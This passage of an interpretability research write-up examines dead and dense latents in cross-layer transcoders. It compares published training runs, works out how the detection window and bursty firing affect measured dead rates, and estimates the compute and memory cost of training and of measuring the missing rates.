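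However dense latents are treated, an intervention can test whether they matter for the prediction. Neuronpedia's viewer can change the activations of a whole group at once (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*), so C and D can be tested together. Setting a dense latent to its average activation is a fairer test than setting it to zero, a value it rarely takes. The test should also measure effects beyond the latent's immediate targets. Ameisen and colleagues point out that direct effects are almost certain to match the graph when attention is frozen, so only effects further along provide real confirmation.

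### The missing measurement

No controlled study appears to have measured whether dense latents make attribution graphs harder to read. Arguments that they do are based on how influence scores are calculated, the difficulty of labelling individual dense latents, and the experience of people who use the graphs. Interpretability scores for single latents cannot answer the question, because a graph with a few unlabelled nodes may still be easy to follow if those nodes are peripheral.

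Without any new training, one could record, for each of a few hundred prompts, what share of the nodes left after pruning are latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, and what share of the influence passes through them. If both shares are small, dense latents are a minor problem, but if much of the influence passes through them, the replacement score overstates how much of the computation a reader can follow.

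Measuring readability directly would require human readers, or language models in their place. They could explain the same predictions from two graphs, one built with an ordinary transcoder and the other with one trained with a frequency penalty, without knowing which was which. The two transcoders should have the same FVU, since otherwise a difference in error nodes could explain the result. The explanations should then be tested on new interventions, because readers might give tidier explanations from a graph without dense latents but predict the model's behaviour less well.

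## How often the failures appear in affordable training runs

Nobody yet knows how common dead and dense latents are in CLTs that a small group could afford to train, because the groups that have trained them rarely publish the numbers. Of the open CLT runs compared below, only those by Zhuo and colleagues have a published dead rate, and those runs needed far more compute than most groups have. None has a published dense rate. Dead rates are also hard to compare, because each depends on the number of tokens it was measured over.

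### The window decides what counts as dead

A latent with firing frequency $f$ stays silent for $N$ independent tokens with probability

$$(1-f)^N \approx e^{-fN}.$$

Zhuo and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in the last 250 optimizer steps, about 8.2 million tokens. A latent that fires once per 10 million tokens on average therefore has about a 44% chance ($e^{-0.82}$) of counting as dead. The table gives this probability for four windows in use. The shortest window comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski, the 10-million-token window from Gao and colleagues, and the longest from the resampling rule of Bricken and colleagues.

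| Latent fires once per | 200,000 tokens | 8.2 million | 10 million | 102 million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 tokens | 13.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 million tokens | 81.9% | 0.03% | 0.005% | 0% |
| 10 million tokens | 98.0% | 44.1% | 36.8% | 0.004% |
| 100 million tokens | 99.8% | 92.1% | 90.5% | 35.9% |

Suppose a tenth of a dictionary's latents each fire once per 10 million tokens. They would add 9.8 percentage points to the dead rate measured over the shortest window, 4.4 points over Zhuo and colleagues' window, and almost nothing over the longest. Converting a dead rate from one window to another requires knowing the distribution of firing frequencies.

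If a latent never fires in a sample of $N$ tokens, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its firing rate is below $3/N$. For 200,000 tokens, that is less than once in 67,000 tokens, and many useful latents could be that rare. For 8.2 million tokens, it is less than once in 2.7 million.

Real latents also fire in bursts, as Zhuo and colleagues observe, because a document about a rare subject tends to mention it repeatedly. If a latent fires once per 10 million tokens on average, but its firings come in groups of ten within one document, there is only one burst per 100 million tokens. The chance that it never fires in a window of 8.2 million tokens then rises from 44% to 92%. Shuffling does little to spread out the bursts in their setup, because the buffer holds 163,840 tokens and each micro-batch removes 8,192. Most of a document's tokens are therefore used within a few dozen micro-batches,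 while the window spans 1,000.

### What a modest budget buys

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a 2-million-latent CLT for Gemma 2 2B on 1 billion tokens takes $3.8\times10^{20}$ operations. That is about 210 hours on one H100 GPU running at half its peak speed, or about 630 dollars at an illustrative price of 3 dollars per GPU-hour. A 5-million-latent CLT for Gemma 2 9B trained on 3 billion tokens would take about 3,844 hours, or 11,500 dollars at the same price.

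Memory may be a bigger obstacle than time. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a residual stream 2,304 numbers wide, so 2 million latents have about 67 billion parameters. Lindsey and colleagues found that the weights can stay in 16-bit precision but that Adam's two running averages generally need 32 bits each. Together these take 10 bytes per parameter, or 670 GB before gradients and activations, which is more than the 640 GB on a machine with eight 80 GB H100s. They had some success with Adam without momentum, and in some cases with 8-bit running averages. Either change would bring the total well below 640 GB.

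Training can also take much longer than estimated. The estimate of 210 hours for Gemma 2 2B roughly matches the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. By the same rule and at the same speed, Draye and colleagues' Llama 3.2 1B CLT, with about 20 billion parameters and 307 million training tokens, should have taken 21 H100-hours. It took 141 (17 hours and 35 minutes on eight H100s), nearly seven times as long. Communication between GPUs and loading activations may account for much of the difference. If the Gemma 2 2B run were slowed by the same factor, it would take about 1,400 hours.

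The runs on Qwen3-8B-Base needed far more compute than that. Zhuo and colleagues timed their training code on 128 GPUs, and the fastest version took 0.355 seconds per step of 8,192 tokens. At that speed, 3.2 billion tokens take about 39 hours, or 4,900 GPU-hours. Their slowest version would need about 14,000 GPU-hours. These totals assume that the whole run used the timed configuration. They cover training one CLT and exclude the earlier search for good settings.

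### Ten rows, two dead rates

The other CLTs in the comparison are for smaller models. BluelightAI's *Introducing Cross-Layer Transcoders for Qwen3* announces CLTs for the 0.6B and 1.7B versions of Qwen3. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) train CLTs on the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions.

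The widths in the table are latents per layer, except for Gemma Scope 2, where they are the release's nominal widths. An empty cell means the published account of the run gives no figure.

| Run | Width | Tokens | Activation function | Remedy for dead latents | Dead | Dense | Window |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, Zhuo and colleagues | 32,768 | 3.2B | JumpReLU | Pre-activation penalty | 41.2% | | 8.2M |
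| Qwen3-8B-Base, Zhuo and colleagues, three variants | 32,768 | 3.2B | TopK | AuxK | 3.0–3.2% | | 8.2M |
| GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues | 32,768 | 100M | ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK | | | | |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Lindsey and colleagues | | | ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK | | | | |
| GPT-2, Draye and colleagues | 24,576 | 209M | JumpReLU | Pre-activation penalty | | | |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Draye and colleagues | 65,536 | 307M | JumpReLU | Pre-activation penalty | | | |
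| GPT-2, Goodfire | 49,152 | 100M | ReLU | | | | |
| Qwen3-0.6B and 1.7B, BluelightAI | 20,480 | 750M | | | | | |
| Gemma 3 270M and 1B, McDougall and colleagues | 256k, 512k | | JumpReLU | | | | |
| CLIP ViT-B, Chatzoudis and colleagues | 12,288 | 10 epochs | JumpReLU, TopK | None in the loss | | | |

Excluding the run names, 35 of the table's 70 cells are empty. The column for dense latents is empty, and eight of the ten rows are missing a dead rate.

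A rate may be high even where its cell is empty. Lindsey and colleagues treat dead latents as a real problem in their runs but give no percentage. Draye and colleagues plot the number of dead latents over training but don't state a final value. Gemma Scope 2's finding that no latent fires on more than 10% of tokens comes from SAEs on the residual stream, so the cell for its CLTs is left empty.

*Cross Layer Transcoders for the Qwen3 LLM Family*, a post about BluelightAI's dictionaries, comes closest to reporting dense latents in these smaller CLTs. It mentions latents with high activations specifically on stop words and punctuation. Whether such latents are dense depends on how many of those tokens each one covers. "The" makes up about one word in twenty of English text, so a latent for that word alone would stay below the 10% cut-off, while one for stop words in general would be far above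 it.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained JumpReLU transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, using a modest 400 million tokens. To limit dead latents, they applied a pre-activation penalty with a coefficient of $3\times10^{-5}$, ten times Anthropic's. In their count over 200,000 tokens, 23% of latents in the 262,000-latent dictionary and 75% in the million-latent one did not fire. Latents that fire too rarely to appear in that sample are unlikely to explain all of the 75%, so a large share of a wide dictionary can go unused even with the penalty.

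### The 41% and the 3%

The comparison by Zhuo and colleagues is the best evidence on dead latents in CLTs. Its L0 values are summed over the 36 layers.

| CLT | L0 | FVU | Dead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK, during training | 360 | 26.98% | 3.0% |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK, after training | 289 | 29.04% | |

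All the dead rates use the same window and number of training tokens, so neither can explain the gap. Some of the 41.2% could still be latents that fire very rarely and would be counted as alive over a longer window.

The JumpReLU CLT also reconstructs worse in every layer than Cross-Layer TopK, despite activating more latents. It was supposed to reach an L0 of 360 as well, but its penalty weakens as L0 approaches the target, and it stalled at 452. In the TopK runs, FVU falls in proportion to $K^{-0.13}$. If the same held for JumpReLU, an L0 of 360 would have raised its FVU by a factor of

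$$\left(\frac{452}{360}\right)^{0.13} \approx 1.03,$$

to about 33.1%. The gap to Cross-Layer TopK would then be 6 percentage points instead of 5. Losing 41.2% of a dictionary should cost about 2.4 points by their scaling law for width, so dead latents would explain roughly two fifths of the gap.

The activation function alone may not explain the gap in dead latents, because the JumpReLU run used the pre-activation penalty and the TopK runs used AuxK.

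The TopK runs followed a fixed schedule for the number of active latents, whereas in the JumpReLU run that number could be controlled only through the strength of the penalty. All the runs used the same optimizer settings, including a peak learning rate of $8\times10^{-5}$, and JumpReLU might have done better with different ones.

The JumpReLU run also skipped the step in Anthropic's recipe that sets each latent's initial firing rate, because the code had no encoder biases. The result may therefore not apply to JumpReLU with encoder biases, although the TopK runs had no biases either and lost few latents.

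The three TopK variants make a cleaner comparison because they share all their hyperparameters and differ only in whether they select active latents within a layer, across layers or across a whole batch. Their dead rates are within 0.2 percentage points of each other, so in this setup the selection method barely affected how many latents died.

Even the 3.0% dead rate for Cross-Layer BatchTopK applies to the CLT during training, not the one a user would run. After training, each latent has a fixed threshold, which the code estimates by averaging the latent's smallest surviving activation over 1,000 micro-batches, skipping those in which it never fired. If a rare latent survived in three of them, with smallest activations of 2, 3 and 7, its threshold would be 4, and activations of 2 or 3 would no longer make it fire. Zhuo and colleagues find that this upward bias is worst for rare latents,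 and it helps explain why L0 drops to 289. The dead rate could be higher than 3.0% with thresholds, but they don't report it.

The 1,000 micro-batches contain 8.2 million tokens. If firing is independent between tokens, a latent that fires on average once per 10 million tokens has a 44% chance of never firing in them, which would leave no activations for estimating its threshold.

Six runs could separate the effect of the activation function from that of the remedy by training JumpReLU and TopK each with AuxK, with the pre-activation penalty and with no remedy. On Qwen3-8B-Base, this would take around 29,000 GPU-hours if all six ran at the fastest speed above. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT for GPT-2 in about 41 GPU-hours, so six such runs would take about 250, which a university group should be able to manage.

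### JumpReLU and TopK in other runs

Other comparisons disagree on which activation function works best. In the joint GPT-2 experiments of Lindsey and colleagues, JumpReLU CLTs performed best at the sparsity levels tested, though they needed more tuning. JumpReLU and TopK performed similarly in per-layer transcoders, and JumpReLU, TopK and ReLU all performed similarly on Llama 3.2 1B. Ameisen and colleagues found that JumpReLU with a tanh penalty gave a slightly better trade-off between error and L0 than the alternatives they tried, but they suspect other choices could do about as well.

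These results only partly conflict with those of Zhuo and colleagues. Lindsey and colleagues judged CLTs by replacement score and used TopK within each layer. By that measure, the JumpReLU CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base also beat Per-Layer TopK, although it had 26% more active latents. The models and training lengths also differ, and careful tuning is easier on GPT-2, where each attempt takes little compute.

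TopK alone doesn't prevent dead latents, since it also left many in the joint experiments without a remedy. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the reverse ranking for single-layer transcoders in the codebase they used for both activation functions. TopK left 68% of a 262,000-latent dictionary silent there, while JumpReLU left 23%. In their other codebase, TopK left only 1% silent, so the ranking depends on the training setup.

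For images, whether JumpReLU or TopK reconstructs better depends on the model. Chatzoudis and colleagues compared JumpReLU with TopK at $K=128$ on three datasets, using two CLIP models with different patch sizes. With the larger patches, TopK left less variance unexplained on every dataset, for example 9.0% against JumpReLU's 11.1% on CIFAR-100. With the smaller patches, JumpReLU left less unexplained on two datasets, for example 4.6% against TopK's 6.3% on COCO, and the two tied on the third. Unless JumpReLU also had about 128 active latents per layer, part of these differences comes from sparsity.

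They also tried a variant that keeps the 128 pre-activations with the largest absolute values. In principle this removes one cause of dead latents, because a latent whose pre-activation is always negative can still fire. The variant reconstructed worse than ordinary TopK in all six settings. It may still have reduced the number of dead latents, but not by enough to improve reconstruction. It could also create dense latents, since a constant offset that pushes a pre-activation far below zero would now keep the latent on.

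Searching over settings can take more compute than the final run. JumpReLU's L0 is hard to predict from the penalty coefficient, so reaching a target L0 takes repeated runs. Five attempts at the Llama 3.2 1B CLT of Draye and colleagues would take about 700 GPU-hours. TopK fixes the number of active latents in advance, so a group with enough compute for only one or two runs has a practical reason to prefer it, provided the group also adds a remedy for dead latents.

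### A short run changes the schedule

A recipe with a low dead rate may not keep that rate in a shorter run. Zhuo and colleagues used a quarter of their training, 0.82 billion tokens, to reduce the number of active latents in their TopK CLTs. That is more than the entire training data of any GPT-2, Llama or small Qwen3 CLT in the table whose token count is known. In a run of 307 million tokens, a quarter would be only 77 million.

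The number of optimizer steps shrinks less than the number of tokens. With the batches of 8,192 tokens that Draye and colleagues use, those 77 million tokens give about 9,400 steps, compared with 25,000 in the longer run. Smaller batches therefore make up for some of the lost steps, but they also make the gradients noisier. Nobody appears to have measured whether steps or tokens matter more for preventing dead latents in a CLT.

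A fixed window for detecting dead latents also takes up a larger share of a short run. A window of ten million tokens is 0.3% of the training data for the Qwen3-8B-Base CLTs but 10% for a CLT trained on 100 million tokens. In the shorter run, AuxK could not act on a latent that was dead from the start until a tenth of training had passed. A shorter window would let AuxK act sooner but would also flag more latents that fire rarely but are not dead.

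When the training dataset is small, the window used to identify dead latents can repeat the same images. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, and the CLIP version with larger patches turns each into 50 tokens, which makes 2.5 million tokens per epoch. A 10-million-token window would cover the same images four times. A latent that never activates in that window might respond to something those images do not contain, so its activations would need to be counted on other images before it could be called dead.

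### Counting takes minutes

Filling the empty cells for released CLTs would take little compute. To find out which latents fire, one has to run the language model and the encoder, but not the much larger decoder. For the Qwen3-1.7B CLT, that takes about 6 billion operations per token. Ten million tokens would take about two minutes on an H100 at half its peak speed, or about 15 minutes if the code were seven times slower.

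The CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base would take about nine minutes at the same speed. Its encoder and the language model together need about 26 GB in 16-bit precision, so a single GPU is enough. Cross-Layer TopK also needs the length of each latent's decoder vectors to rank the latents, but the code can compute this once and store it as one number per latent.

Measuring dense latents takes even fewer tokens. If a latent fires on 10% of tokens, a random sample of 100,000 measures its frequency to within about 0.2 percentage points. One pass over 10 million tokens could therefore produce both missing rates and a histogram of firing frequencies. If the same pass also recorded how many latents had fired at least once by 200,000, 1 million, 8.2 million and 10 million tokens, readers could compare the counts directly with dead rates from other groups.
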